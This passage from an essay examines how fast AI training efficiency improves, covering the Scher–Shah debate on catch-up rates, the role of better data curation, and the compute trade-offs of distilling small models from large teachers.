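Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Scher estimates that it was trained with $7.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, an eleventh of the older model's training compute. In its reasoning mode, it did better than the older model. If the compute required falls 57-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should take 7.1 months, which is close to the actual time between the two models. At the median rate of 16-fold a year, it should take a little over ten months.

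The newer model also wrote far more text, using about 60 million tokens to complete the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Scher estimates that it cost \$38 to run, compared with \$3.40 for the older model. But price is a poor guide to compute here, because the newer model used about a third as much compute on the tests, assuming 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token.

Scher also compared the two models before post-training and found their benchmark results very close, so the newer model needed far less training compute to reach similar results even without long reasoning. The comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from teacher models, better-chosen text or the mixture-of-experts design, but that doesn't matter for someone asking how much compute the next developer will need.

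### Whether to count distilled models

Scher thinks it is unprincipled to leave distilled models out of such estimates, as Ho and colleagues did in their main analysis. Existing models will normally help train later ones by generating data, supplying probabilities or doing some of the research and engineering. An estimate of catch-up that excludes this help therefore describes a situation few developers will face. He allows for exceptions, since a company can cut off a rival's access to its models.

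He is right if the question is how quickly a capability will spread, because that forecast should include every saving that newcomers can use. But Ho and colleagues were studying how capability depends on a model's own training compute, so they had a reason to leave these models out.

The difficulty of deciding which models to exclude supports Scher more strongly. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp learned from specialist models that DeepSeek had made from the same base model. A strict rule would exclude it as distilled, even though that step involved no larger model and the specialists' training was arguably part of its own training.

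### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought Scher's results came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believed their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. He suggested separate estimates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

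Scher had already tested removing one record-setter at a time. In reply to Shah, he removed both models and reran the whole analysis. The weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought the drop in the mean was large for removing only two models, so he preferred the median.

He also argued that a method with such scattered results can't be reliable. When Scher used only the most trustworthy compute estimates, the rates for individual scores ranged from 1.2× to about 19,400× a year. Scher replied that the scatter was a reason to doubt any exact figure, which is why he gave a wide interval. But he said most of the results were still well above 3×. Shah agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress.

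In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho raises similar doubts about the method. He notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies a $5^{12}$-fold improvement per year, or more than 200 million times. Ho's best guess for progress in training is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which overlaps heavily with Scher's. His figure draws on several kinds of evidence, so the case for a rate well above 3 times a year doesn't depend on Scher's lines alone.

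Scher's response to the problem of benchmarks was weaker. Shah noted that developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests, and that test questions may leak into training data. Either would let a later model match an earlier model's score without matching its general ability. Scher called these important limitations. His index also included recent tests of agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Hardly anyone was training models for such work in 2023, so the index may understate how good older models were at the tasks of their time.

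They disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher first compared reasoning to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Later models use the transformer because researchers discovered a better design, and Scher counted that as progress. Shah was concerned that training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources a capability requires, because a reasoning model can make up for less training by doing more work on every question.

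Alibaba's smallest models show how large this effect can be. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) reports that the 9-billion-parameter model generated about 260 million tokens to complete the index, while the largest Qwen3.5 model generated 86 million. The largest model uses 17 billion parameters per token, so it needed roughly $2.9\times10^{18}$ FLOP, compared with about $4.7\times10^{18}$ for the small one. The small model used about 60% more compute and still scored lower, 32 compared with 45.

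Scher thinks the compute a model uses to answer matters little for catastrophic misuse, because a determined attacker can afford it. He cites research in which AI systems found working ways to break into software at an average cost of about \$24 each. Shah replied that today's models are still far from that kind of catastrophe, and that running costs do matter for ordinary economic uses. Both can be right, because a cheaply trained model that is expensive to run could be dangerous in the hands of one attacker without being a cheaper product for millions of users.

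### The forecasts for September 2026

Scher offered to bet on his estimate, but Shah thought arranging a bet would take too much time and gave his own forecast instead. Both forecast the least training compute that any model would have needed to reach 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Their starting point was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which had scored 65.9 and whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP.

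| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | $1.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP | $1.9\times10^{22}$ to $1.9\times10^{24}$ | 20× |
| Shah | about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP | $6\times10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | about 13× |

The two forecasts are much closer than readers would expect from the preceding argument. But Shah added that scores on such an index tend to overstate what he considers catch-up progress, for the reasons he had already given.

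The date has passed, but the forecasts can't be cleanly resolved because Artificial Analysis changed the index. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that the best models scored 73 on the old version and 50 or below on version 4.0. Artificial Analysis also replaced three of the ten tests, and in June 2026 it gave more weight to agentic tasks in version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score fell from 65.9 to 32.9 and then to 25.4, although the model had not changed. A score of 65 on the current index would be a much harder target than the one Scher and Shah had in mind.

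A fairer test is to find a model that beat DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* lists V3.2-Exp at 32.9 on version 4.0, below the 37 that Qwen3.5 35B A3B had scored by April. Alibaba's next version, Qwen3.6 35B A3B, came out that month, well before the deadline, and scored 43.5. Both Qwen models use about 3 billion parameters per token. Qwen3.5 35B A3B also used about a fifth as much compute on the tests as the largest Qwen3.5 model, so its score didn't come from unusually long answers.

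Nobody appears to have published how much text these two models trained on, so their training compute is uncertain. At 3 billion active parameters, Scher's central forecast corresponds to about 11 trillion training tokens and Shah's to about 17 trillion. If Qwen3.5 35B A3B used the same training compute as Qwen3-30B-A3B, the similar model in Scher's comparison, the total would be $7.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. That would be within both men's intervals but a much smaller reduction than either expected.

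Another model may have done better with less compute, and checking a forecast about the lowest compute used by any model requires finding that model. But the minimum would be above Scher's interval only if Qwen3.5 35B A3B had trained on more than 100 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as Qwen2.5-72B. Scher's range therefore looks safe if the model's lead on version 4.0 means it would also have reached 65 on the old index. It is still unclear whether the reduction was nearer to 5 or 20.

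### Catch-up is not frontier progress

Even a confirmed twentyfold reduction would concern only catch-up, which Scher treats separately from progress at the frontier. He suggests that catch-up may be faster because the first model to reach a given level can produce training data for the others and shows other developers that the level is within reach, which encourages them to try. On the other hand, extra compute may bring smaller and smaller improvements at the frontier. Better methods would then be especially valuable there, because the alternative would be an enormous increase in compute.

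He doesn't claim to know how these effects balance. His data can't settle the question because each line tracks only the cheaper models that came after the first model to reach a given score.

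## The view that most of the gain is better data, and what curation costs

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of what forecasters call "algorithmic progress" is better training data. Forecasters usually use the term for any AI progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. One of his examples is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data, because Qwen3 trained on more text, and on text much closer to the tasks that developers test.

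Better data can come from a teacher model, from paid experts or from a good choice of web pages. So even if Millidge is right, how much of the gain is borrowed compute rather than real progress depends on how much of the improvement in data required a stronger model.

### A million-fold improvement

Anson Ho came to a similar view from his own estimate, in an Epoch AI essay, that training becomes about 10 times as efficient each year. At that rate, it should have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts and handles attention and word order differently from GPT-2, but Ho doubts that such changes could explain a factor of a million.

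Ho suspects that better data explains most of the gain, and credits Millidge with the best argument for this. Companies pay as if data matters. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, had revenue of more than \$1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Ho also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

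But he isn't convinced that this explanation fully accounts for the measured progress. Some studies, including his own, tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. His second explanation is that a few design changes save more compute as models get larger, so scaling up makes old inventions look like new progress. He thinks both explanations matter.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides the progress more finely, into changes to the core learning algorithm, ways of handling longer texts, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he thinks no efficiency figure captures. He stresses that he has never trained a language model, but he guesses that changes to the core algorithm, apart from the transformer and well-chosen training settings, have cut training compute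 less than tenfold since 2018. If Ho's figure of a million is also right, everything else must have contributed a factor of at least 100,000, or nearly seven times a year for six years.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. It costs \$73 to train, compared with about \$43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits this 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for hardware tuning and 8 for better data. He guessed these factors to fit the total. Excluding the two hardware factors leaves a 40-fold saving in training compute over seven years, and data accounts for slightly more than half of it on a logarithmic scale. That supports Millidge's view that better data mattered most, but the total saving grew only 1.7-fold a year.

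Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure. Some studies measure capability by how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, and Byrnes points out that better training data helps only slightly with that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) measures prediction and uses an estimate from earlier research that improved datasets contribute a factor of only about 3. Data should matter more when capability is measured with exam questions, because developers can choose training text that resembles them.

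### Whether distillation helps only once

Byrnes attributes a continuing fall in the cost of running models mainly to distillation. He argues that as the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too. A commenter on his post objected that distillation should help only once, when a developer first uses it and small models become much better than they would have been without a teacher. After that, the commenter argued, Google's small Gemini Flash models presumably improve from one version to the next by about as much as the larger Pro models, and distillation adds nothing more unless the method itself gets better.

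Byrnes replied that a 50-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer Claude Opus should be better than one of the same size distilled from an older version. A developer with the newer teacher could therefore match the older version's student with a smaller model. The commenter largely accepted this.

They were talking about different quantities. Suppose small models stay a fixed distance behind their teachers. Distillation sets that distance once, and from then on the students' yearly improvement is simply the teachers' improvement. How efficient the students appear depends on whether their own compute is growing. In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability is $k\ln F+b$. If the teachers' training compute, $F$, grows fourfold a year and their methods become three times as efficient, their capability rises each year by

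$$k\ln 4+k\ln 3=k\ln 12.$$

A student that keeps up without more training compute shows the same rise. An analyst who counts only the student's compute will conclude that training became 12 times as efficient, although a factor of 4 came from larger training runs for the teachers. If the student's compute also grows fourfold, the analyst will measure only a threefold gain, the same as for the teachers. In that case, the commenter is right that distillation adds nothing to the rate.

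Estimates of catch-up progress are closer to the first case, because they track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Distillation could therefore keep raising those estimates for as long as teachers keep growing, even if nobody improved the method. But this assumes that the student stays a constant distance behind its teacher. A student of fixed size may fall further behind as its teacher grows, especially if there is a capacity gap.

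The commenter also questioned whether data and algorithms can be separated. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned from games it played against itself, so its algorithm produced its training data. The two are easier to separate for curated web text, because people wrote the pages and researchers can change which pages they use while keeping everything else the same.

### Same model, different data

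Millidge suggested training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time. Research on filtering web text does half of this by keeping the model fixed and changing the data.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web text that they had cleaned with simple rules and deduplication. They used Meta's Llama-3-70B to grade the educational value of 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier to predict those grades and ran it over the whole dataset. The pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens.

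They trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each dataset. Filtering raised its score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but needed 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next best public dataset on that test. Reaching this score therefore took 8 or 9 times less training compute with FineWeb-Edu than with either Matrix or unfiltered FineWeb. However, the MMLU scores are not far above guessing, so all these models had learned rather little.

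The gain also depends heavily on the test. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu was only about 2 points better. Penedo and colleagues had told Llama to focus on school-level knowledge, which suits exam questions. The model trained on ordinary FineWeb was generally better at predicting text from broad web sources. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu was ahead on HellaSwag after 8 billion training tokens, but FineWeb was ahead on HellaSwag and other common-sense tests after 380 billion. This fits Millidge's view that much of the improvement comes from choosing data to suit the tasks people measure.

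Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a benchmark for comparing such datasets. Participants select text from a shared web crawl and train a model on it with a fixed recipe. The main score combines 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. The researchers tried several filters on a model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Filter | What it relies on | Score |
|---|---|---|
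| Rules and deduplication only | No model judging quality | 27.5 |
| Asking a language model whether a page is helpful | A model that can follow the request | 28.6 |
| Keeping text that a small model finds predictable | A 154-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, books and papers | 29.0 |
| Keeping text where a small model is confident of the next word | The same small model | 29.2 |
| fastText classifier | Examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit | 30.2 |

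Three other filters scored below the first row. Li and colleagues could not fully test how much scores vary between runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

The winner, fastText, is a very simple classifier that uses words and short word sequences. It learned to distinguish random web pages from good examples, which made up half of its training documents. Some of the good examples were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The rest came from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses. Although no strong model graded the web pages, the classifier partly selected for text that resembled a model's writing.

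Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of the pages and called the result DCLM-Baseline. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens of it scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 45.8% for Llama 2 7B, which used seven times as much compute. Some of that saving may come from differences in the training recipe, so Li and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model trained on FineWeb-Edu is a fairer comparison. It scored 37.3% after 280 billion tokens, slightly less than the 38.3% a model of the same size reached after 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the results, because removing text that overlapped with MMLU didn't lower the score.

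So the dataset with the simpler classifier did better than the one that Llama-3-70B had helped to label. That ranking isn't settled, though, because *SmolLM2* (2025) compared training on 350 billion tokens from each dataset and found FineWeb-Edu ahead on MMLU and ARC but DCLM ahead on HellaSwag. A mixture of the two came close to FineWeb-Edu on the knowledge tests.

A more recent pipeline labels pages in advance so that anyone can select a dataset with a short query. For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI used labels from Qwen2.5-32B to train a half-billion-parameter labeller, which then labelled 23.6 billion web pages by topic, difficulty, quality and other properties. To test the selections, Essential AI trained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline and varied only the last 80 billion tokens. The model scored 4.8% on GSM8K, a set of school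 word problems, when those tokens were more DCLM-Baseline, 21.3% when they were mathematics pages selected by query, and 26.4% when they came from FineMath, a dataset built with special classifiers for mathematics. For web code, science and medicine, Essential AI's selections beat the best comparable datasets.

### What the labelling costs

Having a large model read everything would be expensive. Running Llama-3-70B over all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take about $2.1\times10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train it, since Llama 3 also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that selects text suitable for primary-school children, estimates that labelling just FineWeb-Edu with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about \$46 million. That is roughly \$35 per million tokens, which seems high and may include long prompts or repeated passes.

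Labelling a sample takes little compute. If a web page averages 1,000 tokens, as in Essential-Web, grading 460,000 pages with Llama-3-70B took about $6\times10^{19}$ FLOP, less than 2% of the compute for one of the 350-billion-token test runs. Training the classifier also takes little compute. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), which used Qwen3 models to label medical web pages, each classifier took 4 to 7 GPU-hours to train.

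Most of the compute for labelling goes to running the small classifier over the full crawl. For FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, this took 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Wang and colleagues give 4,600 hours for training a 1-billion-parameter model on 380 billion tokens, so the classifier used about as much compute as one small training run. They estimate that a fastText classifier could process the same 15 trillion tokens in 1,000 hours on a machine with 80 ordinary processors and no GPUs.

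Essential AI's approach took much more compute, about 90,000 hours on AMD's MI300X chips. By the usual rule for estimating compute, labelling the 24 trillion tokens took roughly $2.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, more than four times the training compute of one of its test models. Labelling them directly with Qwen2.5-32B would have taken about 64 times as much. Essential AI treats the labelling as a one-off and spreads its compute over all the datasets that people will make from the labels.

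Finding out which filters work can take more compute than using them. Penedo and colleagues trained over 70 models while developing FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, which took about 80,000 H100 hours, over 13 times as many as running the classifier. A company with plenty of chips could do this, but it would be a large expense for a university group, whichever model did the labelling.

Wang and colleagues cut the compute for each test of candidate data from about 1,200 H100 hours to 110 by adding the data near the end of training instead of starting from scratch. Their method first needs a model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. With the same compute per token, that training would take about 13,000 H100 hours, so the method starts to save compute after about a dozen tests.

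### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Some of the largest gains came from steps that use no strong model. Common Crawl, the public archive behind all these datasets, supplies text versions of its web pages, but they contain many menus and other clutter. When Li and colleagues extracted the text again with a better program, their 1.4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 20.7 to 24.1. This 3.4-point gain was larger than the 2.7 points the best filter added in a separate experiment at the same scale.

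Deduplication also depends more on care than on a teacher model. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots of the web, which barely helped. In one of the oldest snapshots, a tenth of the text survived, and it was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Removing duplicates within each snapshot worked much better. They then added simple rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation. Three of these rules together raised the average score by about 1 point.

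Mixing in text that people already consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, is less reliable. Li and colleagues found that it raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points when the web text was poorly filtered, but lowered them by 1.2 points when the web text was the better-filtered DCLM-Baseline. Good filtering may replace some of the benefit of hand-picked sources.

There is less evidence about the value of text that outsiders can't get. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, needed no distillation and only about a tenth of the compute to reach the same HellaSwag scores as two public model families from 2023. Byrnes suspects the difference came from the data, since Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, but better training methods could also explain it. The main public evidence for the value of expert-written data is how much companies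 pay for it.

Dependence on a teacher is strongest in the filters, but even there it is partial. A filter using a 154-million-parameter model trained on human writing gained 1.7 points, compared with 2.7 for fastText. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the choice of good examples mattered more. Examples from OpenHermes and Reddit led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for examples from Wikipedia, books and other web pages. That experiment used OpenHermes and Reddit together, so the model-written examples from OpenHermes contributed at most 3.5 points over the older sources.

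FineWeb-Edu's whole gain over FineWeb came through Llama's grades. But Penedo and colleagues compared those grades with no grades, so their results don't show whether a weaker model or human graders would have done as well.

After publication, the labelling costs other developers almost nothing, because they can download FineWeb-Edu without having access to Llama-3-70B. This makes curation much less vulnerable to a provider's refusal than distillation from a commercial model is. But a published dataset doesn't improve when a better teacher appears, unless someone labels the pages again and the new labels are better.

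A roughly eightfold saving from filtering is substantial, but it explains only a small part of a million-fold improvement. Strict filters also leave too little text for the largest runs. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens and DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion, while Qwen2.5-72B trained on 18 trillion. A developer who needs more could repeat text, have a model rewrite the rejected pages, or loosen the filter. When Li and colleagues kept the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10%, their 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 41.0 to 38.7.

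## What the saving amounts to when the teacher's cost is counted

A teacher model, like a filtered dataset, can serve many students, so the compute used to make it can count towards any one student in full, in part or not at all. Busbridge and colleagues, nearly all at Apple, worked out how much this choice matters. They trained nearly 700 students from teachers and 74 models on ordinary text, using sizes from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted formulas that predict a model's quality and used these to compare distillation with ordinary training at the same total compute.

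### Predicting how good a student will be

They judged every model by its cross-entropy, the average next-token prediction loss on text it had not seen. Lower is better. For a model with $N$ parameters that trains on $D$ tokens of ordinary text, the predicted loss is

$$L(N,D)=E+\left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss, estimated at $E=1.22$ in the formula. The rest of the loss shrinks as the model gets larger or trains on more tokens. The other letters are constants fitted to the results.

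A student's loss $L_S$ also depends on the loss of its teacher, $L_T$:

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{\,c_0}}\left[1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right]^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}.$$

The long second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. Its last bracket has the same form as before and shrinks as the student's size $N_S$ and training tokens $D_S$ grow. The factors in front of it depend on how good the teacher is and on $\tilde L_S$, the loss the student would have reached by training on ordinary text.

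The formula has no separate terms for the teacher's size and training tokens. Busbridge and colleagues varied both and found that they affected the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher with little training and a small teacher with a lot of training produce equally good students if their losses are the same. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

### Why a better teacher can produce a worse student

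Improving the teacher lowers the first term of the formula but raises the second, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At some point the increase outweighs the decrease and the student gets worse, which is called the capacity gap.

With the published constants, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens would reach a loss of 1.99 if its teacher had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion tokens, the student's loss would be slightly higher, at 2.02, although the larger teacher's own loss is much lower (1.66 compared with 1.84). Both teachers are trained on more text than any model in the experiments, so these figures are extrapolations.

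Busbridge and colleagues also prove that the gap arises in a simple mathematical setting, where a model is a weighted sum of patterns and the overall size of its weights is limited. Suppose the correct weights are 3 for pattern A and 4 for pattern B, and the square root of the sum of the squared weights can't exceed 4. A weak teacher that can represent only pattern A gives it the correct weight of 3. A strong teacher can represent both, but the correct weights have a size of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so it has to scale them down to 2.4 and 3.2. Its error is 1, compared with 4 for the weak teacher. But a student that can represent only pattern A will copy a weight of 2.4 from the strong teacher and 3 from the weak one, so it will be more accurate with the weak teacher. This happens because the strong teacher uses part of its limited weight on a pattern the student can't represent.

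The same thing happened with small neural networks trained on an artificial puzzle. Training a large teacher on more data eventually made its student worse, just as enlarging the teacher did. The gap therefore depends on more than size, and a developer could run into it by switching to a newer, better-trained teacher of the same size.

In language models, the size of the teacher can make little difference. In *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 0.4 billion parameters on 1.3 billion tokens and measured its loss in bits per byte of text. Without a teacher, the loss was 0.896. Teachers with 1.3 and 2.0 billion parameters reduced it to 0.871, and one with 3.9 billion reduced it to 0.873. The researchers don't claim that differences this small are statistically significant. Running the largest teacher over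 the text takes about three times as much compute as running the 1.3-billion-parameter one, but the student did no better.

The gap also depends on the student's design. Huang and colleagues tested a version that feeds its final internal state for each token into its processing of the next one. This added about 3% to the parameters, and the student's loss fell from 0.860 to 0.851 as the teachers grew, without rising again. Part of that advantage came from the design, which had a loss of 0.877 with no teacher. The design also needs extra passes over the text during training, which add compute.

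### Four ways of counting the teacher

To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues split the total compute into three parts:

$$C\approx \underbrace{3F(N_S)\,D_S}_{\text{student's training}}+\underbrace{\delta_{1}\,F(N_T)\,D_S}_{\text{teacher's pass}}+\underbrace{\delta_{2}\,3F(N_T)\,D_T}_{\text{teacher's training}}.$$

$F(N)$ is the compute for passing one token through a model with $N$ parameters, roughly $2N$ operations, and $D_T$ is the number of tokens the teacher trained on. The paper uses a slightly more exact expression for $F$, because the computation that relates distant tokens to each other is a larger share of the total in small models. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the analyst counts that part of the teacher's compute and 0 if not, which gives four scenarios.

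| Scenario | Teacher's pass over the student's text | Teacher's training | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Not counted | Not counted | The teacher exists and someone has already stored its outputs |
| Teacher inference | Counted | Not counted | The teacher exists but has to process the student's text |
| Teacher pretraining | Not counted | Counted | A developer trains a teacher for many students and stores its outputs |
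| Both | Counted | Counted | A developer trains a teacher for a single student |

In both scenarios that count the teacher's training, distillation left the student with a higher loss than ordinary training did for the same total compute, except at very large budgets, where the two methods converged. Busbridge and colleagues think this is to be expected, because ordinary training directly minimizes the loss they measured.

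If we don't count the compute used to train the teacher, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training does, but only up to a certain amount of compute, where ordinary training catches up. A student's size limits how good it can get, and a teacher only helps it approach that limit sooner. Larger students take longer to approach their limit on ordinary text, so distillation remains worthwhile up to a larger amount of compute.

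The savings before that point are modest. A student with 500 million parameters needed about three-quarters of the compute of ordinary training to reach a loss of 2.4, and one with 10 billion parameters needed about half to reach 2.2. The paper presents these figures as counting all compute, including the teacher's training, but this contradicts its finding that ordinary training always does better in that case. The figures make sense only if the teacher's training is left out.

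The best choice of teacher also depends on which compute is counted. If only running the teacher counts, the best teacher is a small one trained on as much text as possible, because its size determines the compute for each pass. If only training the teacher counts, the best one reaches the required loss with the least training compute, which means training it on about 20 tokens per parameter. If both count, the best teacher is usually only slightly larger than the student. The very large teachers that companies use in practice make sense mainly because they were already trained for other purposes.

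### How many students repay a teacher

A simple calculation shows how much depends on reuse. Suppose the student with 3 billion parameters learns from the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rules, the compute is:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student on 1 trillion tokens | $1.8\times10^{22}$ |
| Running the teacher over those tokens | $1.4\times10^{23}$ |
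| Training the teacher | $6.3\times10^{24}$ |

Suppose also that distillation cuts the training a student needs by a factor of 3. Without a teacher, the same result would take $5.4\times10^{22}$ FLOP, so each student saves $3.6\times10^{22}$. If the developer stores the teacher's outputs and uses them for every student, the number of students needed to repay everything is

$$n=\frac{6.3\times10^{24}+1.4\times10^{23}}{3.6\times10^{22}}\approx180.$$

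If a developer already has the teacher, the savings from about 4 students offset the pass. Few developers will train the 180 small models on the same text needed to offset the teacher's training compute as well, but most large models are also used for other purposes. If customers' use of the teacher justified nine-tenths of its training compute, the savings from about 21 students would offset the remaining tenth and the pass. The share assigned to customers' use is a matter of judgement, and it changes the answer more than any other number in the calculation.

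Without stored outputs, distillation never reduces total compute for this pair of models, because the teacher would have to process the text again for each student, which takes nearly four times as much compute as the student saves. If the student's saving is threefold, a teacher that runs again for every student must have less than six times the student's parameters, or 18 billion here, for total compute to fall.

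Storing the teacher's outputs is also a serious problem. The models in the study had a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens, so a full set of probabilities takes about 129 kilobytes for each token of text, or 129 petabytes for 1 trillion tokens. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that their whole text collection would need about 260 petabytes, roughly what the Large Hadron Collider recorded in its first ten years.

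They found that a developer can discard most of this. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, which is a large drop in quality. But when they gave the ordinary next-token loss a weight of 30% in training, the student's loss was within 0.01 of what the full probabilities achieved. At about 6 bytes for each of the 128 tokens, the stored outputs for 1 trillion tokens of text would take up less than a petabyte. They are still useful only for students that train on the same text with the same tokenizer.

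Meta avoided a separate teacher pass for some of its Llama 4 models by training them alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, a method Epoch AI calls codistillation. The larger model has to process the text for its own training anyway, so providing its probabilities to the smaller model takes little extra compute. Outsiders who can only send questions to a finished model can't do this.

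The weakest part of the calculation is the constant factor of 3, because the formula from Busbridge and colleagues implies that the saving shrinks as the student trains for longer. With their constants, the example works out as follows:

| Student's training tokens | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the 70B teacher | Ordinary tokens needed to match the distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
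| 60 billion | 2.16 | 2.08 | 2.9 times as many |
| 250 billion | 2.06 | 2.05 | 1.3 times as many |
| 1 trillion | 2.00 | 2.02 | 0.6 times as many |

The formula's error is about 0.02 at these losses, so the two methods are effectively tied in the last two rows. A threefold saving is plausible at 60 billion tokens, but at 1 trillion there is no saving to offset the compute used for the teacher, however many students share it. Distilling from the 10-billion-parameter teacher works slightly better at 1 trillion tokens, but its advantage over ordinary training is only 0.01, also within the error.

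Developers now train small models on trillions of tokens. If the formula held for these models, distillation during pre-training would be close to pointless. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that a developer could begin with distillation and switch to ordinary text later, but they did not test this.

### What the formula doesn't cover

These results may not apply to every kind of distillation. All the models trained on C4, a single collection of English web text, and the longest runs repeated some of it. C4 is poor preparation for reasoning tests, and most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and on GSM8K's school word problems. On simpler English tests, the scores closely followed the loss. The experiments therefore can't show whether a teacher saves more when the goal is mathematics or programming.

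The teachers also had no better data than the students. Each teacher trained on a different part of C4, so its student could have learned most of the same things from more C4 text. Commercial teachers often train on expert-written data or with reinforcement learning, which a student's developer may be unable to reproduce at a reasonable cost. Distilling from such a teacher may save much more than the formula predicts.

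Every student in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments was trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They expect their broad conclusions to hold for students trained on text the teacher wrote, but they have not tested this and recommend that someone does.

Compute and storage needs are different for written text. Writing the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's smaller models took less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used to train R1, whereas the teacher's pass in the earlier example took about a fiftieth of its training compute. Even if DeepSeek threw away nine answers for each one it kept, the writing would still have taken less than a thousandth. Text is also easy to store, at a few bytes per token.

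Epoch AI says these students had access to R1's probabilities, while Busbridge and colleagues class them as trained on its text. The compute is almost the same either way, because a model calculates the probabilities whenever it generates text.

So for output distillation, the saving depends almost entirely on how much of the teacher's training is counted. The student's pre-training is easy to overlook too. If Qwen2.5-32B was trained on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version, its pre-training took about $3.5\times10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly as much as R1's training. One pass over R1's 4 billion tokens takes less than $10^{21}$ FLOP. A figure for the distillation stage alone would leave out both the teacher's training and the student's pre-training.

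Even a small saving would therefore exceed the compute used to write the text. If R1's text saved the student only 1% of its pre-training compute, the saving would be more than 100 times the compute used to write it. It would take about 115 such students for the total saving to cover R1's training as well as the writing. The 1% is only an illustration, since no one has measured the saving for general ability as Busbridge and colleagues did for prediction.

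### What the rules count

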